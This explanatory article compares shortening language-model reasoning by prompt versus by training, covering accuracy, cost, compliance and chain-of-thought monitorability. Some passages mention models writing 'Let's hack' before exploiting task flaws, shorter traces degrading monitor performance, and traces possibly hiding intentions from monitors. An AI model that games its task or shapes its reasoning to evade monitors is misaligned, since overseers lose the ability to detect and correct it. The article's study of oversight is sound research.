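# Shortening AI reasoning by prompt or by training: what each does to the model and its reasoning trace

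## What are the two ways to shorten a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working notes, often long ones, before it gives an answer. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought or the reasoning trace. The notes help the model with hard problems, but they take time and cost money to produce, so developers and users have looked for ways to shorten them. A user can ask for brevity in the prompt, with an instruction such as "be concise" or a word limit, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Or a developer can train the model, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) until it writes short notes without being asked. The first method can be called prompted brevity and the second trained compression.

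*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of the field, divides methods in nearly the same way, into "training-free" and "training-based". The difference is that its training-free group includes merging two models, which changes the weights without any training. Whether the weights change is what matters most for understanding what brevity does to a model.

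### What a trace costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. A model produces tokens one after another, so a trace ten times as long takes about ten times as long to write.

The price of a reasoning trace rises in proportion to its length. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its reasoning models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, and the company charges for them as output even though the user never sees them. GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, is listed at $50 per million output tokens on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. At that rate, a 20,000-token trace costs $1 and a 500-token trace costs 2.5 cents.

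Some of this reasoning adds little. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared a reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-following one and found that the reasoning model wrote five to eight times as many tokens even on problems that both solved. Researchers call this overthinking. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows in advance which problems the ordinary model will solve, but using fewer tokens clearly has commercial appeal. OpenAI advertised Astra as "trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens".

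### Why anyone wants to read it

People use reasoning traces to monitor models, so the shortest trace that leads to the right answer is not necessarily the best one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from most of the large AI companies, argued for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. For example, models have written "Let's hack" in their traces before exploiting a flaw in their task.

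Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful material in a trace. The first is necessity. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token runs through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the late layers can get back to the early ones only through the written text. A model therefore has to write out some of its work when a calculation has enough dependent steps. This argument is weaker for designs that reason in internal states instead of text, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists among the threats to monitoring. The second reason is propensity, meaning that a model tends to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks it could do without writing anything down.

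Shortening puts the voluntary notes at most risk, because the model does not need them and a method can remove them without lowering accuracy. A monitor may have been relying on those notes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that, across 13 evaluations, models are easier to monitor when they think for longer, and that reading the trace works far better than watching only actions and final outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a drop in monitorability from the previous model and attributes most of it to shorter, less informative traces, some of them empty or nearly so. It is natural to guess that Astra's token-saving training caused the drop, but this has not been established.

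### Imitation and reward

According to *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026), users first prompted models to reason step by step by giving them templates, and developers later trained models to do so unprompted. Developers can use either of the two kinds of training discussed below to shorten the reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The developer collects questions paired with good responses and adjusts the weights so that each token of a good response becomes more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. If the responses contain short traces, the model learns to write short traces. Because the examples must exist before training starts, the developer can inspect them and remove the bad ones.

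Reinforcement learning is closer to trial and error. The model writes several responses to the same problem, a program scores each one, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For a maths problem, the score may simply be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody shows the model what a good trace looks like, so the trace changes only in ways that help the model reach high-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues think the trace is useful for oversight partly because developers don't train it directly.

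Training can shorten a model's reasoning with a length penalty, a term in the score that makes longer responses worth less. Suppose a model writes three correct responses, of 200, 900 and 4,000 tokens. Scored on correctness alone, they tie. With a length penalty, the 200-token response scores highest, and training makes responses like it more common. That response may be short because the model left out padding, skipped a check that happened not to matter this time, or guessed. The score is the same in each case, so training reinforces whatever made the response short.

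### One problem, two traces

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, illustrate prompted brevity with a sum for schoolchildren. Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny, and has 12 left. How many did he give away? Under an ordinary request to think step by step, the model writes a numbered list, which in paraphrase runs:

> Jason starts with 20 lollipops. After giving some to Denny he has 12. The number he gave away is the difference between the two amounts. That is a subtraction: the starting number minus the remaining number. 20 − 12 = 8. So Jason gave Denny 8 lollipops.

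Under a request for at most five words per step, with a few worked examples to copy, it writes:

> 20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8.

Over a whole set of grade-school problems, GPT-4o averaged 205 tokens and 4.2 seconds per response with the ordinary request, against 44 tokens and 1.0 second with the terse one. (GPT-4o is a chat model that reasons when asked, not a reasoning model. Whether reasoning models comply so readily is a separate matter.)

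Anyone who has seen the question can follow the terse version. But it no longer mentions the lollipops, so a reader with only the trace could not tell what x stands for.

### The condition and the weights

A little notation makes the difference between the routes exact. Write x for the question, y for everything the model writes in response (trace and answer together) and c for the brevity instruction. A language model assigns a probability to each possible response, building it up token by token:

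```
p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) · p(y2 | x, y1) · p(y3 | x, y1, y2) · ...
```

The model then samples, token by token, from this distribution. The two routes alter different parts of the expression:

```
prompted brevity:      y is a sample from p(y | x, c)
trained compression:   y is a sample from p'(y | x)
```

A prompt adds text to the condition, the part to the right of the bar, and leaves the function p unchanged. Training replaces p with a new function p', which then applies to every question anyone asks the model.

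If a user drops c and starts a fresh conversation, the model samples from p(y | x) again, exactly as before. This is true by construction and needs no experiment. Dropping c within the same conversation may not be enough, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, according to its guide, carry reasoning from earlier turns into later ones by default. Terse notes from the start of a conversation can therefore still be part of the condition later.

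Traces from p' can also be shorter on kinds of problems the developer didn't train on. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train small reasoning models for brevity on 2,223 competition maths problems. All three methods also shortened the traces on MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test not used in the training.

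In principle, a prompt can change a model's reasoning more than training does, putting p(y | x, c) further from p(y | x) than p'(y | x) is. The model conditions every token on the instruction c, so c can alter which steps the model writes, in what order, and whether it checks them. The two routes can also lead to similar results. In a training method called self-distillation, the developer trains the model to write without the instruction what it used to write with it, so that p'(y | x) comes close to p(y | x, c). If the match were perfect, nobody could tell from a trace which route had produced it. The routes would differ only in what the model wrote when it wasn't asked to be brief.

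The two approaches can be combined. One method tested by Lewis-Lim and colleagues trains a model to obey a target length stated in the prompt. The result is p'(y | x, c), with both new weights and an instruction, so any change in the model's traces could come from either.

### Four questions inside one belief

A common view is that a prompt leaves a model's reasoning habits and the readability of its trace intact, while training changes them permanently. Korbak and colleagues raise the worry about training, warning that a length penalty might cause a model to "shortcut important reasoning steps", and OpenAI noted in its 2025 evaluation work that limits on reasoning length create an incentive to reason less. The claim about prompts seems to rest mainly on the fact that a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

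The view runs together at least four questions, and the answers need not line up:

- Does the trace get shorter? A model can ignore an instruction, and training can fall short of its target.
- Do the model's reasoning habits change? Habits include checking a result, going back after a mistake and trying a second method, and also consistency, meaning how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again. A trace could lose half its words and keep every one of these, or lose the checks and keep the words.
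- Can people or monitors still read the trace and use it for oversight?
- Does the change last? For a prompt this asks what remains once the instruction has gone. For training it asks whether later training, or a request to think at length, brings the old behaviour back.

Much of the confusion comes from claims like "a prompt leaves legibility intact", which can mean two things. It can mean that the model writes as legibly as before once the prompt is removed, which is true but uninteresting, because the prompt never changed the weights. It can also mean that the trace written under the prompt is as legible as the one the model would have written without it. That is a claim about p(y | x, c), and unchanged weights are not evidence for it. Knowing that the model would have written more clearly without the prompt doesn't help a monitor in a working product, because the monitor reads what the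 model writes with the prompt in place.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

The question about oversight needs splitting again, since a trace can fail a reader in different ways.

Legibility is whether a human or another model can read and follow the trace. Davies and Bearman propose to score it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The score covers only readability, so a legible trace may be wrong or may misrepresent how the model got its answer. Under the grading instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for example, a trace in a different language from the user's question can score 0 for legibility while still containing every step the model needed. Roytburg (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead scores a trace by how well weaker models can finish the task when they see only part of it. The choice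 of measure matters a good deal for research on brevity, because a skipped step counts against a trace on Roytburg's measure, whereas a short, clear trace with a gap in it could still do well on the 0–4 scale.

Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects what determined the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked models to predict diabetes from patient records. The untrained Olmo3-7B, a small open model, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others. Its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor, which matched its behaviour. If its answers had tracked age instead, the same sentences about glucose would have been just as legible but unfaithful. Because a test like this can't observe the model's internal computation directly, the study measures how much the trace helps a second model predict the first model's answers for similar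 patients.

Monitorability is whether a monitor that reads the trace can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour. In another test by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a medical question includes an added sentence saying that most of the doctor's colleagues believe A, where A is wrong. If the model switches to A, the test is whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the sentence swayed it. A single clause in the trace may be enough, so a shortened trace could remain monitorable even if it no longer fully explains the model's answer. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, so a better one can raise the same trace's score.

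Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that faithfulness should not be treated as a proxy for monitorability. In one of their cases, a model claimed that a piece of code reserved too little memory because stray null characters would make it underestimate the length of a text. The claim is false, since the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character. A jury of three language models had enough information to judge the analysis, including the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, but could not judge it correctly and unanimously accepted it. Two human reviewers rejected it.

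Their other study shows why a monitor's success proves little about faithfulness. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did just as well, so it is unclear whether the trace contributed anything. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, and the faithfulness of the traces remained unverified.

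## How do brevity prompts work, and what do they cost in accuracy?

A brevity prompt makes terse output more likely, but nothing enforces it, so the model can still exceed any limit the user states. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* that the people who rated responses during training may have preferred detailed ones, which would have taught models to explain at length even when a user only wants the answer.

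The simplest brevity prompt is "Be concise", which doesn't specify what the model should cut. Researchers have also tried more specific instructions, hoping to shorten responses further. Two that later studies often revisit are Chain of Draft, which limits the length of each step, and TALE-EP, which limits the length of the whole response.

### Chain of Draft

Xu and colleagues, who supplied the lollipop example, tell the model to think step by step but to keep only "a minimum draft for each thinking step, with 5 words at most". The model may take as many steps as it needs. The prompt also includes worked examples with drafts the researchers wrote by hand, and these examples matter a great deal.

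With the examples in place, GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, fell from 95.4% to 91.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 95.8% to 91.4%. Each model used about a fifth of the tokens but made roughly twice as many mistakes. Other tasks showed little or no loss. On questions about dates, GPT-4o lost two points and Claude gained nearly three. Both models tracked a coin through a series of flips without error under either prompt, and both did slightly better with drafts on questions about sport.

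The method's headline figure, that it can use as little as 7.6% of the tokens, also comes from the sports questions. It cut Claude's responses from 189 tokens to 14, and GPT-4o's from 29 to 15, or about half. The 7.6% is therefore due in large part to how long Claude's original responses were on an easy task.

Chain of Draft works much less well without the examples. Claude then scored 65.5% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 61.9% with no reasoning, so the drafts lost nearly all the benefit of reasoning. GPT-4o scored 84.4%, compared with 94.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought*, also tested the prompt without examples, and Claude scored 67.7%. In their test, limiting the whole answer to 45 words raised the score to 89.4%, but used 138 tokens, compared with 75 for Chain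 of Draft.

Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contains too few such drafts for models to write good ones without worked examples. Accuracy also drops in small models, with Qwen2.5-3B (about 3 billion parameters) falling from 59.1% to 43.1% on GSM8K. Users who type a brevity instruction into a chat window are unlikely to add worked examples, so the weaker figures are probably closer to what most of them would get.

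Savings are also smaller on software. Yang (2025), in *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 300 real tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from issues in open-source projects. Drafts cut the average response from 1,188 tokens to 658, or 55% of the original length. Yang contrasts this with the 7.6% and attributes the difference to the density of technical language. The 21% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on GSM8K is a fairer comparison, since the 7.6% did not come from a mathematics task.

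Part of the remaining gap exists because each response includes code, which the five-word rule does not shorten. When Yang asked for code with no reasoning, the average response was 277 tokens. If the code takes up about that much under every prompt, the reasoning alone shrank from about 911 tokens to 381, or 42% of its original length.

The code got a little worse. A language model scored about 50 of the patches, and the average fell from 8.7 out of 10 to 8.2, while correctness fell further, from 9.2 to 8.4. These scores are weaker evidence than test results would be, but the failures Yang describes are plausible. In a task involving a login system and a database, the drafts missed how the two were connected, and in a reorganisation of data models they left out code that depended on the models. A variant in which the model briefly assessed and then refined its draft scored 8.6, but its responses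 were still 67% as long as the originals.

### Letting the model set its own budget

A fixed limit is too high for some questions and too low for others. Han and colleagues' method, TALE-EP, tries to fit the limit to the question by prompting the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and asks the model to "estimate the minimum number of tokens required" for a complete and accurate response. The second puts that estimate into an instruction such as "Let's think step by step and use less than 50 tokens".

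In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to work out how long a ship takes to return at 30 miles per hour after sailing out at 50 from 1 to 4 PM. The model estimated a budget of 26 tokens, then used 68 to reach the right answer, 5 hours. That was more than twice its budget, but an ordinary step-by-step response took 271 tokens. The budget encourages brevity even when the model exceeds it.

Lowering the token budget in a prompt can make the model write more. On a problem about adding up the hours of five after-work activities, GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity". They say it happens because the model ignores a limit it cannot meet and goes back to reasoning at length. That can't fully explain this case, because 157 tokens is still well below the 258 it wrote with no budget.

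The rebound is clear in individual questions but may not be typical. In another of their tests, Han and colleagues set the budget at the model's usual length for each question, and then at a quarter, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of it:

| Budget, as a share of usual length | Average tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 654 | 76.9% |
| 1/4 | 245 | 75.8% |
| 1/16 | 222 | 75.8% |
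| 1/32 | 223 | 69.2% |

Here, cutting the budget from a sixteenth to a thirty-second neither shortened nor lengthened the responses, but it lowered accuracy by more than six points. That loss is arguably a better reason than elasticity to avoid very small budgets.

To find the best budget for a question, Han and colleagues lower the stated budget step by step and stop when the answer becomes wrong or the response stops getting shorter. This search requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used on new questions. A related method, TALE-PT, uses the results as training data, while TALE-EP has the model guess the budget instead. The guess fell in the right range 61% of the time and otherwise missed it by an average of 110 tokens.

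Across six sets of maths problems, TALE-EP cut GPT-4o-mini's average response from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Output fell to 32% of its original length, but cost fell only to 41% because users also pay for the text they send. The effect on accuracy was worse for harder problems. Accuracy rose by three points on GSM8K, but fell by five on middle-school problems from another benchmark and by eight on its college-level problems, from 78% to 70%.

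### Thirty-one prompts on the same questions

Prompts are difficult to compare across studies because each study has its own questions and settings. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, ran 31 prompts through the same test on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. The test had three sets of 500 questions: GSM8K problems, the MATH-500 competition problems, and maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

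Each prompt changed one instruction in a fixed template. Some limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others changed the style, for example by forbidding spaces, and a few had the model reason in Chinese. The table shows accuracy and average response length in tokens for seven of the prompts on MMLU-Pro Math.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
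| Only give the final answer | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |
| Think step-by-step (the default) | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| Only use bullet points | 75%, 185 | 76%, 167 | 70%, 194 |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
| Respond in Chinese | 75%, 326 | 76%, 311 | 74%, 363 |

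Telling GPT-4o to "be concise" cut its token use by 29% and lowered its accuracy by one point. Telling it not to use proper grammar cut token use by 68% and lowered accuracy by two points, a drop that could easily be chance with 500 questions. These figures don't measure how easy the ungrammatical version is to read.

When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against response length, almost all the prompts fell close to a single curve for each model and set of questions. For GPT-4o, accuracy climbs steeply from 42% at 10 tokens and is nearly flat from about 190 tokens on. The researchers conclude that accuracy depends mainly on how much the model writes and much less on the form it takes, so prompts that produce responses of the same length give about the same accuracy. They except uninformative text such as blank space, and note that the curve fits better for stronger models and easier questions.

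The exceptions are large enough to matter in practice. Llama scored lower when told to use numbers and equations than when told to use bullet points, even though it wrote about 50% more. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini scored 72.8% with 121 tokens when told to abbreviate words, and 92.2% with 97 tokens when told to use bullet points.

Chain of Draft, which was not among the 31 prompts, is harder to reconcile with the single curve. Using it without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% on GSM8K at 74 tokens per response. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only numbers or equations, scored 96.0% on a sample of the same benchmark at 66 tokens. The two studies may have used different releases of the model, but that seems unlikely to explain a thirty-point gap. The curve is a fair summary of how sensible prompts behave, but a new prompt may not fall on it.

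### How few tokens a question needs

Lee and colleagues explain the curve with a hypothesis about individual questions. For a given model, they propose, each question i has a minimum length τ_i, which they call its token complexity. The model answers correctly if its response is at least that long and incorrectly if it is shorter, whatever the prompt:

```
correct = 1   if   length of response ≥ τ_i
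correct = 0   if   length of response < τ_i
```

For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one MATH-500 question under all 31 prompts. With two exceptions, responses longer than about 53 tokens were right and shorter ones were wrong, so the question's token complexity is about 53. On this question, an instruction that cuts the response from 300 tokens to 60 leaves the answer right, but one that cuts it from 60 to 45 makes it wrong. A benchmark contains questions with many different thresholds, so accuracy declines gradually as responses get shorter.

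Lee and colleagues estimate each question's threshold by choosing the length cut-off that best separates right responses from wrong ones. On average, these cut-offs classify 90% to 97% of responses correctly, depending on the model and the benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they choose each cut-off after seeing the responses it classifies, and a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong can be classified perfectly whatever the response lengths.

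*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives independent support for part of the idea by proving minimum trace lengths for three tasks in a simplified mathematical model of a Transformer. In this model, only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part each time the system writes a token. One task is to decide whether a string of n ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros. If the trace is too short, the system cannot distinguish between some two strings with different correct answers, so it writes the same trace and answer for both and gets one wrong. The number of tokens must therefore grow at least in proportion to n, whatever the wording.

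Tomlinson and colleagues also tested reasoning models on the three tasks. GPT-5.2's traces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input, and performance fell substantially when the reasoning budget was too small. The models often wrote far more than the proofs require, so their traces could have been shorter. These results support the minimum length that Lee and colleagues propose, but they don't show that every response above it will be right, as Lee and colleagues also propose.

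If the hypothesis holds, it gives a limit on how much any prompt could save. The ideal prompt would make the model write exactly τ_i tokens on each question it can solve and nothing on the rest, so the lowest possible average is:

```
T* = (1/n) · (sum of τ_i over the questions the model can solve)
```

For GPT-4o on MATH-500, responses averaged 635 tokens with the default prompt and 505 with "be concise", a 1.26-fold reduction. The limit is 172 tokens, a 3.69-fold reduction. The gap is wider on GSM8K, where "be concise" gave a 1.40-fold reduction and the limit is 10.90-fold.

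The gap exists because the same instruction applies to every question. Suppose a test has two questions, and the model needs at least 50 tokens to answer one correctly and 450 to answer the other, but normally writes 600 on each. A prompt that shortens both responses equally can cut them to 450 tokens each before the model gets the harder question wrong, which saves 25%. If the model instead wrote 50 tokens on the easier question and 450 on the harder one, it would save 58% and still get both right.

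Models partly adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o wrote more on harder questions under every prompt, even prompts that set the same word limit for every question. But it also wrote long traces for questions it could answer without reasoning.

TALE-EP's first stage is meant to close this gap by asking the model to guess the difficulty, but this does not seem to improve on the adjustment the model already makes. When Lee and colleagues ran TALE-EP with GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro Math, it fell slightly below the curve, with lower accuracy than the "no proper grammar" prompt and more tokens. Its response lengths also tracked the estimated thresholds no better, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.54.

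The method that did come close to the limit was to ask the model for an answer with no reasoning, check it, and ask for a full trace only if the answer was wrong. This requires a perfect checker, which is available for a benchmark with an answer key but rarely elsewhere.

### Newer models and harder problems

Apart from Tomlinson and colleagues' experiments, nearly all these results are from 2024 and 2025. They come mainly from chat models such as GPT-4o, not reasoning models, and the evidence on accuracy is mostly about mathematics. Reasoning models may not comply with a brevity prompt, as the next section discusses. Several studies from 2026 test accuracy and cost on newer systems.

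Brevity prompts mostly save money on easy questions. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told eight models to answer in a telegraphic style, without articles, prepositions or conjunctions. The questions came from GSM8K and four sets of yes/no or multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 1.4 to 2.4 times cheaper on average, with little loss of accuracy on the multiple-choice sets. The savings were largest where the answer was a single letter or a yes or no, and smaller on GSM8K, which needs several steps of arithmetic. GPT-5.4 got cheaper on only two of the five sets, because its users pay mostly for hidden reasoning tokens.

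Adeyemi and colleagues also found that measured accuracy can be misleading when the marking program fails to find a model's answers. The program could find an answer in only 49% of ordinary responses from Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, but in 88% of its terse ones. This difference accounts for much of the model's apparent 35-point gain on science questions when it wrote tersely. A similar problem might explain an odd result in Lee and colleagues' data, where "be concise" raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on MATH-500 from 55.4% to 67.0%, though nobody has checked.

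Some researchers think brevity can improve reasoning. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that word limits raised the accuracy of four large models by 26 points, and argues that large models make mistakes because they write too much. The gain was measured on 115 problems, which Hakim picked out of 1,485 because small models had done better on them than large ones. Since the problems were selected partly for the large models' failures under the ordinary prompt, almost any change of prompt would probably have raised their scores. Testing a reworded prompt with no word limit would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. The models are also older ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

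Brevity prompts lower accuracy most on hard problems. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, sorted difficult maths problems by how long a model thought about them when given no special instruction. On problems where GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, normally thought for more than 10,000 tokens, both Chain of Draft and TALE-EP lowered its accuracy. Chain of Draft also sharply lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the harder problems. These results fit TALE-EP's eight-point loss on college mathematics and the threshold idea, which predicts that the questions needing the most tokens fail first when responses shrink.

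The size of the effect is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which gives the model hints from similar problems. They also ran Chain of Draft without worked examples, where it was already known to be weak.

Ordinary testing can miss this kind of loss. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (when it runs a command or edits a file) and to 100 words in its final response unless the task needed more. The line did not mention the model's thinking. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one showed a 3% drop for both Claude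 Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

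## Do reasoning models obey a request to think briefly?

Anthropic's 25-word limit applied to text that Claude Code's users see. A reasoning model writes most of its tokens before that, in the trace, where instructions have much less effect. For example, in *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to add 10 and 5 and to use fewer than five words when reasoning. Its trace began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words" and continued, though its answer was just "15".

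Shortening only the answer saves few tokens. In *DART* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote about 5,420 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and 85% of those tokens were in the reasoning trace.

### Compliance in the trace and in the answer

ReasonIF has 300 items, each pairing a question with one instruction about how to reason. The questions run from grade-school arithmetic to advanced science. The instructions are to stay under a word limit, use a particular language, write only in capitals, avoid commas, use the JSON data format, or end with a fixed disclaimer. Software checks whether the model complied.

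Kwon and colleagues gave the items to six open models in two versions. In one, the instruction applied to the trace; in the other, the model had to write out its reasoning in the answer, and the instruction applied only there. Average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 25.0% and 78.7%. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, though OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its answers.

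The models may not know which part of their output counts as reasoning, but compliance hardly changed when Kwon and colleagues told three models exactly which tags enclose it. Together AI's *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), a post about the same benchmark, shows a possible case of this confusion in another model, GPT-OSS-120B. Told to reason only in Spanish, it solved the problem in English, then ended the trace with a note to "produce Spanish reasoning then final answer", as if the instruction were about the answer.

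OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found similar resistance in a larger test of 13 reasoning models, with over 13,000 tasks. Compliance in the trace ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The traces often included remarks that the model was failing to comply, but the failures continued. OpenAI's examples involve lowercase letters, forbidden keywords and added phrases, so this is only indirect evidence about brevity. OpenAI welcomes the result because a model that can't reshape its trace on request may also be unable to hide its intentions from a monitor.

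Training for reasoning seems to be part of why models resist instructions. OpenAI reports that one small model's compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, and that models comply less when they think for longer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) also found that models often follow instructions less well after training for long reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, link the resistance partly to the stock phrases models use to open their traces. They also find that an instruction makes compliant wording more probable even when the model fails to comply.

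Some models are less resistant. Van Deventer and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how well models followed eight kinds of instructions about their reasoning traces, none of them about length. GLM-5.2, a large open model from 2026, scored 0.50 when given only the instruction, while Qwen3-32B scored about 0.08 and Olmo-3.1-32B about 0.03. The low figures from 2025 may therefore not hold for newer models.

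### How to tell whether a word limit worked

A model can meet a word limit by accident if its trace would have been short anyway. Kwon and colleagues therefore set the limit at the 20th percentile of the model's trace lengths without the instruction. About a fifth of its ordinary traces are shorter than that, so a score of 20% means the model ignored the instruction. They calculated a separate limit for each source of questions. The limit for one competition problem was 860 words, which is not especially short.

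All the limits come from GPT-OSS-120B, which generally wrote the shortest traces of the six models, so the 20% baseline is exact only for that model. A wordier model that ignored the instruction would score below 20%, so one that scored 20% had probably shortened its traces somewhat.

Accidental compliance also raises the overall score. Of the 52 items that specify a language, 14 specify English, so a model that always reasons in English passes 27% of them by default. If GPT-OSS-120B ignored every instruction and reasoned in English, it would still pass those 14 items and a fifth of the word limits, scoring about 8% overall, half the six-model average of 15.6%.

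A single kind of instruction can also account for most of a model's score. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed all 52 instructions about which language to use. Since no model passed more than 25% of the 300 items, DeepSeek-R1 obeyed at most 23 of the other 248 instructions, which include the word limits.

Asking again helps a little. When Kwon and colleagues showed each model its failed trace and told it to try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, with especially large gains on word limits, but no model reached 45% compliance. Some of the gain on word limits may not be due to obedience, because models often write less on a second attempt, when their earlier reasoning is already in context.

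Kwon and colleagues also found that models comply less on harder questions. Across the five sources of questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78. But each correlation is based on only five points, and harder questions also produce longer traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule. Adjusting for length lowered the correlation from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B, but barely changed it for three of the other models.

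### Asking for 10% less, or 90% less

A pass-or-fail test can't show how much a model shortened its trace. Zhang and colleagues measured this directly by asking Qwen3-8B to cut its reasoning by a stated percentage. The prompt was a single sentence, such as "Please reduce 90% of the tokens in your Chain-of-Thought process." On MATH-500, where the model normally wrote 4,602 tokens of reasoning and scored 94.6%, the results were:

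| Reduction requested | Actual reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.7% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 27.1% | 95.4% |
| 30% | 30.4% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 29.6% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 37.2% | 95.8% |
| 60% | 31.6% | 95.2% |
| 70% | 34.6% | 94.6% |
| 80% | 39.5% | 95.6% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 95.2% |

Qwen3-8B shortened its reasoning when asked, but the size of the requested cut had only a weak effect. Asking for a 10% cut shortened the trace by nearly 30%, while asking for a 90% cut shortened it by less than 45%. The second request set a target length one-ninth that of the first, but the resulting trace was only a fifth shorter. The model may have had no good way to follow the number, since it would have needed to know how long its trace would otherwise have been.

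Accuracy stayed level throughout, so about 40% of the reasoning was unnecessary on these problems. The test can't show how accuracy would have changed if the model had actually cut 90%.

### The same prompt on different models

Zhang and colleagues also tried the two prompts from the previous section, Chain of Draft (at most five words per step) and TALE-EP (a token budget that the model estimates for itself). Chain of Draft shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 74% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and by 37% on MATH-500. It shortened them by only 5% on AIME, a much harder competition, where the traces were longest, at about 15,000 tokens per problem.

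With Chain of Draft, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, going from 95.7% to 95.6%, while GPT-4o lost four points. Qwen3-8B may have lost less because it complied less with the request to be brief, rather than because reasoning models have an advantage. Even after a 74% cut, it wrote about 500 tokens of reasoning per problem, whereas GPT-4o's whole response was 44 tokens.

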